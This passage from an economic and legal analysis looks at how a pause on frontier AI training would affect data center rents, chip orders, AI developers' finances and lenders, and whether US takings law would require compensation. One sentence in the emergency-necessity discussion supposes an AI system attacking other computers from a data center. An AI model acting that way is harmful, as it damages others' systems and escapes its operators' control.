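The formula also assumes that demand from the permitted uses stays at its level on the day of the ban, and this assumption matters more than the exact elasticity. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows by 25 percent in under three months. If demand for inference grew that fast during a pause, it could absorb the chips freed by a research ban within about three months.

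Owners could be hurt if demand stopped growing while chips kept arriving. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. If the stock tripled again and demand stayed flat, rents would fall by two-thirds at an elasticity of 1, on top of the fall caused by the ban. Chipmakers would presumably cut production long before that. The price shock could be temporary if the permitted uses keep growing, but that growth may depend on new models.

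### What happened to Ethereum's chips

Something similar happened to graphics cards on September 15, 2022, when it became impossible to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Until then, people could earn the currency by using the cards to make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Ethereum replaced mining with a system that relies on deposits of the currency. Miners had been using the equivalent of perhaps 15 million graphics cards.

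Many of them moved at once to the next-best use, mining Ethereum Classic, an older and much smaller currency that accepted the same kind of mining. The computing power devoted to it rose roughly fivefold within about a day. But miners of a currency share a fixed total payout however many there are, so five times as much computing power meant a fifth of the income per card (an elasticity of exactly 1). Ethereum had been paying miners around $20 million a day, while Ethereum Classic paid less than $1 million. Most miners could no longer cover their electricity costs, and about half of the computing power on Ethereum Classic left within weeks.

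Many of the cards went to gamers. A used RTX 3080, a popular card among miners, cost well over $1,000 at the start of 2022 and around half that by the autumn. Most of the fall came before the switch in September. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in the spring, the switch was widely expected, and Nvidia was about to release new cards. An announced pause might likewise push down the price of AI chips before it took effect.

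AI chips would have some advantages over the miners' cards. A research ban would remove perhaps a quarter of their use, whereas Ethereum had provided more than nine-tenths of the income from mining with graphics cards. Inference customers can also spend more when prices fall, whereas the mining reward was fixed. Electricity took a large part of a miner's income, but Alderson puts it at about 1 percent of what Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, so rents could fall a very long way before it made sense to switch the chips off.

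The miners could sell their used graphics cards to millions of ordinary buyers, such as gamers with home computers. Owners of AI chips would have to find customers within the computing industry. Hardly anyone has a use at home for a server with eight H100s, which draws about ten kilowatts, and a liquid-cooled cabinet of newer chips only works in a data center.

A few miners found better uses than gaming. CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began as an Ethereum miner and had moved into cloud computing before Ethereum mining ended in September 2022. The Canadian miner HIVE later rented out some of its 38,000 Nvidia cards for AI and other work. Few people expected that market when mining ended, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until eleven weeks later.

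## Which losses would remain if the data centers kept working?

If the data centers kept working, their owners would keep most of the value of their finished sites. The larger losses would fall on companies that depend on growth, especially chipmakers waiting for next year's orders and AI developers whose investors are funding models that don't exist yet. Through long leases and debt, an AI developer's losses could then spread to its landlords and their lenders. In one investor's model of a two-year pause, American share prices fall 28 percent even though AI revenue hardly drops.

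### The loss at one data center

Suppose a data center earns 30 a year in rent, costs 5 a year to run, and has chips with four years of useful life left. Ignoring interest, it is worth:

**(30 − 5) × 4 = 100**

Now suppose that a ban on research frees enough chips to lower rents by 20 percent, which is what happens if it frees a fifth of the world's AI compute and the elasticity of demand is 1. The site is then worth:

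**(24 − 5) × 4 = 76**

The stranded loss is 24, plus any conversion costs. If the government shut the site, the owner would lose 100, minus whatever the building and used chips would sell for.

The value falls by a larger percentage than the rent because the running cost stays at 5. If the site cost 15 a year to run, the same fall in rent would cut its yearly profit from 15 to 9, a loss of 40 percent. Most AI data centers would lose a smaller share of their profit than that because their chips cost far more than their electricity.

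| What happens | Value in present use | Value in next-best use | Conversion cost | Stranded loss | Loss as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents fall 11% | 100 | 87 | 0 | 13 | 13% |
| Rents fall 20% | 100 | 76 | 0 | 24 | 24% |
| Rents fall 36% | 100 | 57 | 0 | 43 | 43% |
| Rents fall 20%, four years left, costly conversion | 100 | 76 | 5 | 29 | 29% |
| Rents fall 20%, two years left, costly conversion | 50 | 38 | 5 | 17 | 34% |
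| Rents fall 20%, six years left, costly conversion | 150 | 114 | 5 | 41 | 27% |
| Rents fall 20%, but the chips last a fifth year | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Shutdown | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Owners of older chips have less to lose in total, but the cost of conversion takes a larger share of it. Conversion can cost money even if the owner buys no equipment, because a site that stood empty for three months while a new tenant moved in would lose 6 in rent.

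The chips might last a fifth year if the restraint also slowed the arrival of better ones, as the ban on chip research in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. With two extra years the site would be worth 114, so its owner would gain from the restraint. A cap on training alone would probably not slow the arrival of better chips, because Nvidia could keep designing faster ones for inference.

### How fast do AI chips lose value?

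People in the industry disagree about how long an AI chip stays worth running. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thinks a chip can train models for 18 to 24 months and then handle inference for around five more years, according to Duffy's CNN article *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*. Bader also estimates that about 9 percent of AI chips fail each year. At that rate, nearly a third would fail within four years.

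If Bader is right about the two stages, a ban on training would often only bring forward a change the owner already expected. Suppose the owner of the example site planned to train for two more years at a rent of 30 and then serve users at 24. The site would be worth 88 without the ban and 76 with it, so the loss would be 12 instead of 24. This estimate holds for a single site, but a ban that freed millions of chips would also lower the rents the owner was counting on for the last two years.

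Much of the public argument is about depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of a chip over the years a company expects to use it and reduces reported profit each year. The computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $5.6 billion, which comes to $0.9 billion a year over six years or $1.9 billion over three, but the company has already spent the cash in either case.

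Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, believes the large cloud companies overestimate the useful lives of their chips. They assume four to six years, while he thinks two to three is realistic. According to National Law Review, he estimates that the shorter lives could reduce the companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over several years from 2026. A skeptic quoted by Fortune (2025) put the economic life at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year.

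Nvidia replied that its customers base their estimates on how long they have actually used the chips. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. That is good evidence that old chips last, but it doesn't show that they earn much, because a fully used chip can still rent for very little. The cloud companies also disagree with each other. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

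Rents have supported each side at different times. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported in November that rents for Nvidia's 2020 and 2022 chips had slumped as shortages eased. By the autumn of 2026, SpaceX could ask about $5 an hour for H200s, from the 2022 generation. Burry's view therefore looked wrong in 2026, but the high rents came from a shortage that a research ban might end.

Where electricity is scarce, owners may also replace chips that still work, because newer chips can do more computing with the same power. A pause that reduced demand for new chips would give them less reason to do so.

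Both estimates of chip life weaken the sunk-cost objection. If chips are nearly worthless after two or three years, a pause can't destroy much value in the ones already installed. If they last six years or more, owners have more to lose but also more years to earn money from inference.

### Chip orders and unfinished sites

Chipmakers have already sold the chips in existing data centers, so a change in how those chips are used costs them nothing directly. But they would lose future orders, and this loss could be much larger in percentage terms than the data center owners' loss. Suppose customers have 100 chips and plan to have 200 next year, so they will order 100. If a ban reduces the number they want by 20 percent, to 160, they will order only 60, a fall of 40 percent. If they had planned to grow more slowly, from 100 to 150, the same ban would cut their orders from 50 to 20, or by 60 percent.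 Orders to replace worn-out chips would make these percentage drops smaller.

Repurposing increases chipmakers' losses, because each chip moved from research to inference is one that an inference company doesn't have to buy new. Data center owners and Nvidia therefore have quite different interests in what happens to existing hardware.

For an unfinished site, the loss depends on how much the builder still has to spend. Suppose a data center costs 90 to build and will be worth 100 when finished, until a ban lowers that to 76. A builder who has spent 10 would have to spend another 80 to finish a site worth 76, so it will stop. It loses the 20 it would have gained by finishing without the ban, less whatever it gets for the land and the grid connection. A builder who has spent 30 needs only 60 more, so it will finish and gain 16 instead of the 40 it had expected.

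The nearly complete sites would therefore open during a pause and add to the supply of chips for inference, which would push rents down further.

### What investors in AI developers are paying for

Anthropic's investors are mostly paying for profits it hasn't made yet. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion for its share sale. Fortune (2026) calculated that, at the usual price-to-earnings ratio for large technology companies, a $2 trillion Anthropic would need $59–79 billion of profit a year. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. At that revenue, Anthropic would have to keep 74 to 99 cents of every dollar as profit to justify the $2 trillion valuation.

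Some of the growth could come from wider use of existing models, but the company's plans depend on better ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A pause that bound everyone would remove both the risk of losing the race to build better AI and the profits from winning it.

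A cap's effect on the leading developers would depend heavily on its level. If it were set near the size of today's largest training runs, weaker competitors could catch up by training at the cap, and customers would start choosing by price. Under the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody new could reach the frontier, and the companies already there would face less competition than they do now.

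### Would AI developers be profitable without training?

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August 2025, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company" (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). If that were true of the whole industry, a pause might make loss-making developers profitable, and their landlords and lenders would face little risk.

It was probably not true of OpenAI when he said it. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated the company's income and costs for the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross margin of around 30 percent. After salaries, marketing and administration, but before research spending, the margin was about −5 percent, with a plausible range from −30 to 10 percent. This calculation leaves out the roughly one-fifth of revenue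 that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

OpenAI's accounts for the full year look worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives leaked figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Without research, OpenAI would have broken even only if research had accounted for almost $21 billion of those costs. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated research costs at $15 billion, which would leave a loss of about $6 billion.

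Two estimates of OpenAI's 2024 results differ partly because they exclude different costs, but neither is close to "very profitable." Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very critical of the industry, calculated that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion even without training costs. Sevilla and colleagues find that it roughly broke even, but they exclude all research costs and stock compensation.

OpenAI's finances may have improved in 2026. Claw Times, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting on internal documents, says the company could make a small operating profit that year, excluding the cost of computing for research.

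Altman's claim fits Anthropic better. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of about $0.7 billion. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the same period. Without any of that spending, and with the same revenue, the company would have had an operating profit of about $9 billion, or 55 cents on each dollar of revenue.

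That is an upper limit, because a ban on training would not eliminate research spending. Some of it pays engineers who maintain the products, and much of it pays for computers that Anthropic has already agreed to rent. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that the company usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and compares it to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full.

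Repurposing its research chips would save Anthropic money only if they replaced something else it was paying for. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and spent $5 billion on short-term computing. If research used half of its compute, moving those chips to customers could have replaced the short-term rentals and turned the loss into an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. But nearly all of the $5 billion seems to have gone to SpaceX, which would have lost that revenue.

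A pause would also help developers by keeping their models current for longer. GPT-5 earned about $2 billion of gross profit in its four months as OpenAI's leading model, while OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research in the four months before its release. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn the money back, but competition made it outdated sooner. During a pause, no rival could release a much better model, but rivals could still charge less. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra.

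### How leases and debt spread the losses

A lease determines who loses when rents fall. Suppose the owner of the example site has a tenant who must pay 30 a year for four years. If market rents drop to 24, the owner still receives the full rent, and the tenant overpays by 6 a year, for a total of 24 over the lease. The stranded loss is the same size as before, but the tenant now bears it. If the tenant goes bankrupt after one year, the owner has to find a new tenant at a rent of 24 and loses 18 over the remaining three years.

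Anthropic has made a great many promises of this kind. Its first public prospectus listed $630 billion of computing contracts, and Tully calculates that it can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. The total had risen to about $895 billion by the amended version a week later. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031, Sacra reports. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the payments would average:

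**($447.5 billion − $69.8 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $116 billion a year**

That is well above the $80 billion a year Anthropic was taking in at the end of October, so the company has to grow to pay for computing it has already ordered. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and Tully expected the share sale to raise another $100 billion. That money could carry it through a short pause, but a long one would probably force it to renegotiate unless revenue from existing models kept rising.

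Google and Amazon are among the largest landlords, with contracts worth about $111 billion and $110 billion in the draft prospectus that Parekh describes. Both have other large businesses and could survive losing a tenant. Nscale and Lambda, two much smaller cloud companies, had contracts worth up to $86 billion combined, and a default by Anthropic could ruin them.

The largest deal in the prospectus is with Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips. Anthropic agreed to $161 billion of five-year equipment leases, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. That averages $32 billion a year, or 40 percent of Anthropic's annualized October revenue. Leasing spares Anthropic from paying for the chips up front, so someone else has to pay for them first.

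That somebody is often a group of lenders. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that was "off-balance-sheet," meaning the debt would not appear in Anthropic's own accounts. It was in syndication, which is when the arranging banks sell shares of a loan to other lenders. In such a lease, the developer's rent repays the loan, and the chips are usually the security if the rent stops. A pause could make it harder for the developer to pay while also lowering the value of the chips.

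Borrowing also magnifies the owner's loss. If the owner of the example site owes 60, a fall in the site's value from 100 to 76 reduces the owner's stake from 40 to 16. If the owner owes 80, the same fall eliminates the stake and leaves the lenders short by 4. With 90 percent debt, as at Meta's Hyperion campus, the lenders would be short by 14, the kind of loss that Meta's guarantee covers.

Some reports understate landlords' risk. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* says SpaceX built the first clusters at Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt and could recover its spending in under a month. The $2.7 million can hardly include the chips, since the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $28 million per megawatt. SpaceX seems to have built cheaply, but paying for the hardware would take far more than a month of rent.

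After a default, the chips would normally keep running, because the lender would take over the site or sell it, and either owner would have good reason to operate it. The damage would come from the lenders' losses and from new projects they then refused to finance.

### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried to estimate how a pause would affect share prices. In his scenario, job losses and serious accidents persuade governments in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency enforces strict limits on data centers above a threshold that roughly corresponds to the best AI released in 2026.

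McCluskey assumes that spending on training falls by 90 percent and that AI improves at a fifth of its former speed. In this scenario, cheaper chips lead to more inference, which offsets part of the lost spending. Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the research they want to stop. After the pause, progress resumes at half the rate it would have had without regulation.

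The table gives his main results. "Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies, here Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Companies selling AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
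| The rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

McCluskey projects a total first-day loss of about $20 trillion, nearly seven times the market fall of November 2026. AI revenue stays almost level, at $930 billion in 2027 and $911 billion in 2028, but would have reached $1.52 trillion without the pause. If McCluskey is roughly right, share prices would crash even if repurposing kept the data centers in business, because investors had already paid for the growth they expected.

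He also varied his assumptions one at a time. "Dependence on new training" is his measure of how much of AI's near-term value requires new frontier training runs.

| Assumption (middle value) | Milder value | Fall in S&P 500 | Harsher value | Fall in S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on new training (0.5) | 0.25 | 22.2% | 0.8 | 31.2% |
| AI's importance to economic growth (0.7) | 0.4 | 22.5% | 0.95 | 31.8% |
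| Speed of progress after the pause (50% of unregulated speed) | 75% | 24.5% | 30% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (2 years) | 1 year | 27.5% | 4 years | 29.6% |

People who favor repurposing tend to think existing models hold most of AI's value, which implies that little of it depends on new training. Halving the assumed dependence reduces the fall in shares only from 27.8 to 22.2 percent. If AI also matters much less to the economy than McCluskey expects, shares still fall 18.9 percent.

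In the model, a one-year pause does almost as much damage as a two-year pause, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the slower progress he expects afterwards. The crash might therefore be much smaller if a government could convince investors that full-speed development would resume, but that promise would defeat the purpose for people who want a lasting restraint.

### How much weight can the model bear?

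The inputs are McCluskey's own judgments, and he calls some of them "fairly arbitrary." He assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. AI revenue would then reach $200 trillion, almost twice the world's current annual output. He also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If investors actually expect more ordinary growth, they would lose less from a pause.

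One line of the output is also a reason for caution, because it implies that AI companies lose $840 trillion of market value, more than eleven times the combined value of all the companies in the model. The 27.8 percent figure therefore can't follow directly from the lost revenue, and must depend heavily on separate assumptions about how investors react. McCluskey built the model partly to protect his own portfolio, which was full of AI stocks, and he thinks a pause is more likely than most people do. His figures are best treated as a careful investor's guess at the size of the crash.

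Critics reply that share prices can crash without economic output falling. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet American output grew slightly in both 2001 and 2002. A crash does still reduce household spending, and a common estimate is that households spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If American households bore the whole $20 trillion loss, they would spend $600 billion less a year, or roughly 2 percent of American output. The real effect would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and prices partly recover within the year.

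Shareholders could not recover their losses by moving their investments elsewhere, since someone who sells after a crash has already lost the money. The argument that investment would move is more convincing for real resources, because electricity, construction crews and engineers could go to other industries, although more slowly than investors can switch stocks. McCluskey's results partly support this. He expects AI companies to borrow less during a pause, which would put interest rates at about 7 percent in 2029 instead of 11 percent. He also expects companies outside AI to recover almost completely within a year.

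Some critics think a two-year pause is the wrong case to study, because the dangers that justify a pause would take much longer to resolve. Investors might also doubt that a temporary pause would end on time, or that the government would go on letting the data centers run. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance that officials will close the example site after its first year. It would earn 19 in that year and then, on average, 70 percent of the remaining 57:

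**19 + 0.7 × 57 ≈ 59**

The site would be worth 59 instead of 76, even if the closure never came.

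## Would continued use weaken legal claims and political resistance?

In the United States, a data center owner who could still sell inference would have a weak claim to compensation for a ban on frontier training. An owner whose site the government shut down would have a stronger but still uncertain claim. Continued use should also reduce resistance from companies that rent out computing. It would reduce resistance much less among AI developers and chipmakers, who would lose growth that inference can't replace.

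### When must a government pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation," so the government would have to pay for a data center it seized. A rule that only limits how owners use their property is harder to classify, because almost every regulation makes something less valuable.

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Kansas banned making alcoholic drinks in 1881, and the brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, published by Oxford University Press, recounts that a federal court ruled in favor of another Kansas brewer. A year after that ruling, however, the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed Mugler nothing. He still controlled the building, could sell it, and could use it for anything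 lawful.

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978). The railroad that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, which would have brought in at least $3 million a year. The city had made the station a landmark and refused permission. The Court weighed the size of the loss, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking. The railroad could still run the station at a reasonable profit, and it could transfer its unused building rights to other sites nearby.

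*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) added a stricter rule for total losses. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beach lots before a state law stopped him from building houses on them, and a trial court found that the law had made the lots worthless. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must compensate the owner when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

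### An owner who can still sell inference

If Congress banned frontier training but allowed inference, the owner of a training site could not rely on *Lucas*, because the site would still earn money.

The owner might define the property more narrowly and argue that the ban had taken the whole value of the right to train. The railroad made this kind of argument about the air rights above Grand Central, and the Court answered that it considers "the parcel as a whole." The Court left some room for the argument in a footnote in *Lucas*, where it wrote that if a rule makes a developer leave 90 percent of a tract untouched, it is unclear whether the developer has lost everything on that part or only some of the value of the whole tract.

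A court would probably then turn to the size of the loss. The example site was worth 100 before the ban and 76 after it, a loss of 24 percent. In *Penn Central*, the Court cited earlier decisions that had upheld a zoning law that cut a property's value by 75 percent and a ban on a brickyard that cut it by 87.5 percent. For the example site to lose 75 percent, its yearly rent would have to fall from 30 to 11.25:

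**(11.25 − 5) × 4 = 25**

That is a 62.5 percent fall, which would happen only if a ban freed about 40 percent of the world's AI compute and demand responded weakly to lower prices.

Most of the 24 percent loss would also be hard to attribute to the rule's application to that site, because it comes from a fall in rents across the whole market. A neighboring data center that had never trained a model would lose just as much, and its owner would have no claim because the ban would not restrict its operations.

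The owner's best argument probably rests on expectations, since a training ban would end the use the site was built for, whereas New York's law let the station keep operating as it had for 65 years. But Mugler's brewery and the brickyard also lost their existing uses, and their owners received no compensation. An owner who bought chips in 2026 would also struggle to claim that a limit was unexpected, since California's legislature had already passed a bill requiring shutdown tools for advanced models (the governor vetoed it) and the heads of several leading developers had called for a slowdown. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) describes how the Trump administration made data centers a national priority and told agencies to speed up their permits. The owner could cite that support in reply, but encouragement to build a data center falls short of a promise about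 what it may be used to compute.

The character of the rule would mostly favor the government, because a training limit is a general safety measure and the government would not be using the chips itself. But Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Penn Central*, objected that the city had made a few owners bear the burden of something that benefited everyone. The majority rejected this objection, partly because the law covered more than 400 landmarks. A frontier developer could make the same objection more forcefully than the railroad did, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

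### An owner who has to shut down

Even a full shutdown might not support a claim under *Lucas*, because that decision protects land more strongly than movable property. The Court said that owners of movable property should know a new rule might make it worthless. Chips and other computing equipment, the largest part of a campus's cost, are probably movable property. The land and building would get the stronger protection, but they would still be worth something for ordinary computing, so their owner might not have suffered a total loss.

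The closest precedent may be a wartime order from October 1942, when the U.S. government closed nonessential gold mines so that skilled miners would move to copper and other metals needed for weapons. The order lasted almost 33 months, and the government estimated that it might owe the owners $30–60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. The government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and the order let the mines' mills and machine shops take on approved war work. A court might be less likely to side with the government in peacetime, and the case is older than *Lucas*.

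A temporary shutdown would be harder still to challenge. In 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (Environmental Law Institute, 2002) called the ruling a major blow to property rights advocates. The Court reasoned partly that land recovers its value when a ban ends. Because chips don't, the owner of the example site could fairly say that Lake Tahoe was the wrong comparison. The site earns 25 a year for four years, so a 32-month shutdown would cost it about 67 of its 100.

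The government might also argue that it acted in an emergency. Under *Lucas*, it may not have to pay for property it destroys out of actual necessity, such as to stop a fire. That exception might cover switching off a data center from which an AI system was attacking other computers, but it would be hard to apply to a policy meant to last ten years.

### Claims that might survive

Few lawyers, if any, seem to have published an analysis of a training limit under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. The closest work concerns other measures. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, examines laws that force developers to disclose trade secrets. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that the *Penn Central* test would let the government ban a foreign web service such as TikTok without paying compensation. A 2026 post on the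 legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to expropriate AI companies would be unconstitutional, but a limit on use would not change who owns them.

A licensing system would probably make developers hand over details of their training methods, which could lead to trade secret claims. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, when it ruled that the government could owe pesticide makers compensation for using data it had promised to keep secret. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish general information about their training data. A judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any real secrets, and the case is on appeal. Musser suggests that regulators avoid promising secrecy and set up an arbitration process for compensation, so that the government could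 pay a successful claim without losing the whole law. A training limit could include the same process.

Owners might bring a different kind of claim over on-site inspections. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It also said that health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings. Data center inspections would probably fall under that exception, especially if the owner needed a permit anyway. Scher and colleagues' proposal to force owners of small clusters to move their chips to a monitored site would be easier to challenge.

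Unfinished projects have already produced lawsuits, though over construction bans rather than training limits. In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, banned new data centers for a year. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued, claiming that the ban had made those rights worthless. It sought more than $100 million, and by June 9 the county had backed down, as Beck (2026) reported in *Texas County Walks Back Data Center Ban After $100M Suit*. No court had awarded the company anything. K&L Gates thought the company's best argument might be that Texas counties have no power to impose such a ban, an argument that wouldn't help against limits set by Congress. Still, a rural county can't easily risk owing $100 million, so a doubtful claim can be enough to make it back down.

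A developer is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, over a blocked 750-megawatt project. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the developer had invested $11 million and claims "vested rights," meaning the project was too far along for a new rule to stop it. The law firm Vorys explains that in some states a complete permit application is enough to establish these rights, while others also require official approval and substantial spending. A training limit would give developers much less to sue over, because they could still finish the building and rent it out for inference.

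Foreign investors may also have claims under investment treaties. K&L Gates notes that these treaties can protect them better than American law does, if they arrange their investment properly before a dispute begins.

### Germany's payments to nuclear plant owners

Germany did pay companies after it closed their nuclear plants, but mostly because it had broken specific promises. In 2002 it set a quota for how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In late 2010 parliament extended those lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it withdrew the extension and set a closing date for every reactor.

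The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of this in 2016. It found no expropriation, since the state had not acquired the plants, and held that the companies had no general right to compensation for losing the extra 12 years. But parliament owed them compensation for quotas from 2002 that they could no longer use under the new shutdown dates, and for investments they made between the extension and the accident. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received roughly €1.4 billion, RWE received €880 million, and two other companies shared the rest. The companies had reportedly wanted around €19 billion.

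The owners could use the reactors only to generate nuclear power, but they could transfer quotas from a closed reactor to one still running. The court found that E.ON and EnBW could use up their quotas this way and that RWE and Vattenfall could not, which is largely why RWE and Vattenfall received most of the compensation. An AI developer that could move its chips to inference would be in a position more like E.ON's.

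German courts can also require partial payment when a rule is lawful but unfairly harsh, whereas an American owner usually gets full value or nothing. A training limit that cost owners a quarter of a site's value might lead to some compensation in Germany and none in the United States. The closest American parallel to the German case would be one in which the government licensed a training run, let the company buy chips for it, and then withdrew the license.

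Vattenfall, which is Swedish, also pursued Germany through international arbitration under an energy treaty, and dropped that case as part of the settlement.

### What climate economists found

*All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models a government that announces a carbon tax and later has reasons to change it. The tax influences which power plants companies build, but once the plants are built, the investment can't be undone, and the government may give in to lobbying or seek more revenue. Investors who foresee this will not trust the government to keep a moderate tax. In the model, the only credible policies are no tax and a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil energy.

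Which of the two policies wins depends on the lobbying power of people who own land and fossil resources, not on that of energy companies, including the owners of existing plants. One likely reason is that an energy company can make its next investment elsewhere, while the owner of a coal deposit can't move it.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a coal deposit is probably a site with a large grid connection. The site would be just as useful for inference, so its owner would have little reason to fight a training limit. But a frontier developer's technical lead over its competitors is also hard to use elsewhere, and it would lose much of its value under a limit. The model does not directly show whether site owners or developers would be stronger in a fight over AI.

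The problem of credibility carries over more easily from climate policy to a training cap. If companies expected the government to lift a cap once they complained, they would keep building training clusters, which would lead to more complaints. In *Climate policy & stranded assets* (2020), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Steckel suggests giving decisions about the carbon price to an institution independent of the government. An independent agency could likewise set a training cap to make it more credible.

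Aiming the rules at new investment can also reduce resistance. *Instrument Choice and Stranded Assets in the Transition to Clean Capital* (Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2017) compares a carbon price with performance standards for new equipment and with "feebates," which charge buyers of dirty equipment and reward buyers of clean equipment. The carbon price had the lowest total cost, but it imposed immediate losses on owners of polluting plants. The standards and feebates cost more overall, but they left no stranded assets and protected the income of the companies most likely to object. Rozenberg and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between political feasibility and cost.

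The equivalent for AI might be a rule that requires new data centers to use inference-only chips or slow links between groups of chips but exempts existing sites. Such a rule would fail to restrain training. An old coal plant adds only a little to total emissions, so exempting it does limited harm, but a single old training cluster could produce the model the rule was meant to prevent. A training limit therefore has to apply to existing sites from the first day and can exempt only their other uses.

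A data center's other uses are worth much more than a coal plant's. The trade-off that Rozenberg and colleagues found should be milder for data centers, because a rule can bind existing data centers immediately and still leave them most of their income. Chips are also replaced faster than power plants, in perhaps five years rather than decades. This matters because Hallegatte and Rozenberg, in *All hands on deck*, expect a carbon tax to become easier to introduce as the economy replaces its dirty equipment.

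The comparison applies least well to AI developers. An electricity company can close a coal plant, build a wind farm and sell the same product, but no permitted investment would let Anthropic or OpenAI sell a better model.

Even for climate policy, evidence about resistance is fairly limited. A survey of four leading journals from 2017 to 2020, summarized by the Berlin School of Economics, found that much research on climate economics ignores stranded assets. Campiglio et al. (2026) find that the dirtiest assets could be retired early at low total cost, and that the main obstacle is how quickly clean capital can grow. Even a low total cost, though, can fall on a few people with effective lobbyists.

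### Who would still fight a training limit?

| Group | What continued inference would preserve | What it could not replace |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that rent out computing | Most of their rent | Higher rents from customers who train |
| AI developers | Revenue from existing models | Profits from better models |
| Chipmakers | Orders to replace old chips | Orders for rapid expansion |
| Local governments | Taxes on working sites | Taxes on equipment that owners no longer buy |
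| Utilities | Electricity sales to finished sites | Sales to canceled projects |

Companies that rent out computing should be the easiest to win over. Google and Amazon, however, have mixed interests because they rent computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, and develop their own models. A provider with no stake in a frontier developer would mainly want a clear rule and customers who could pay.

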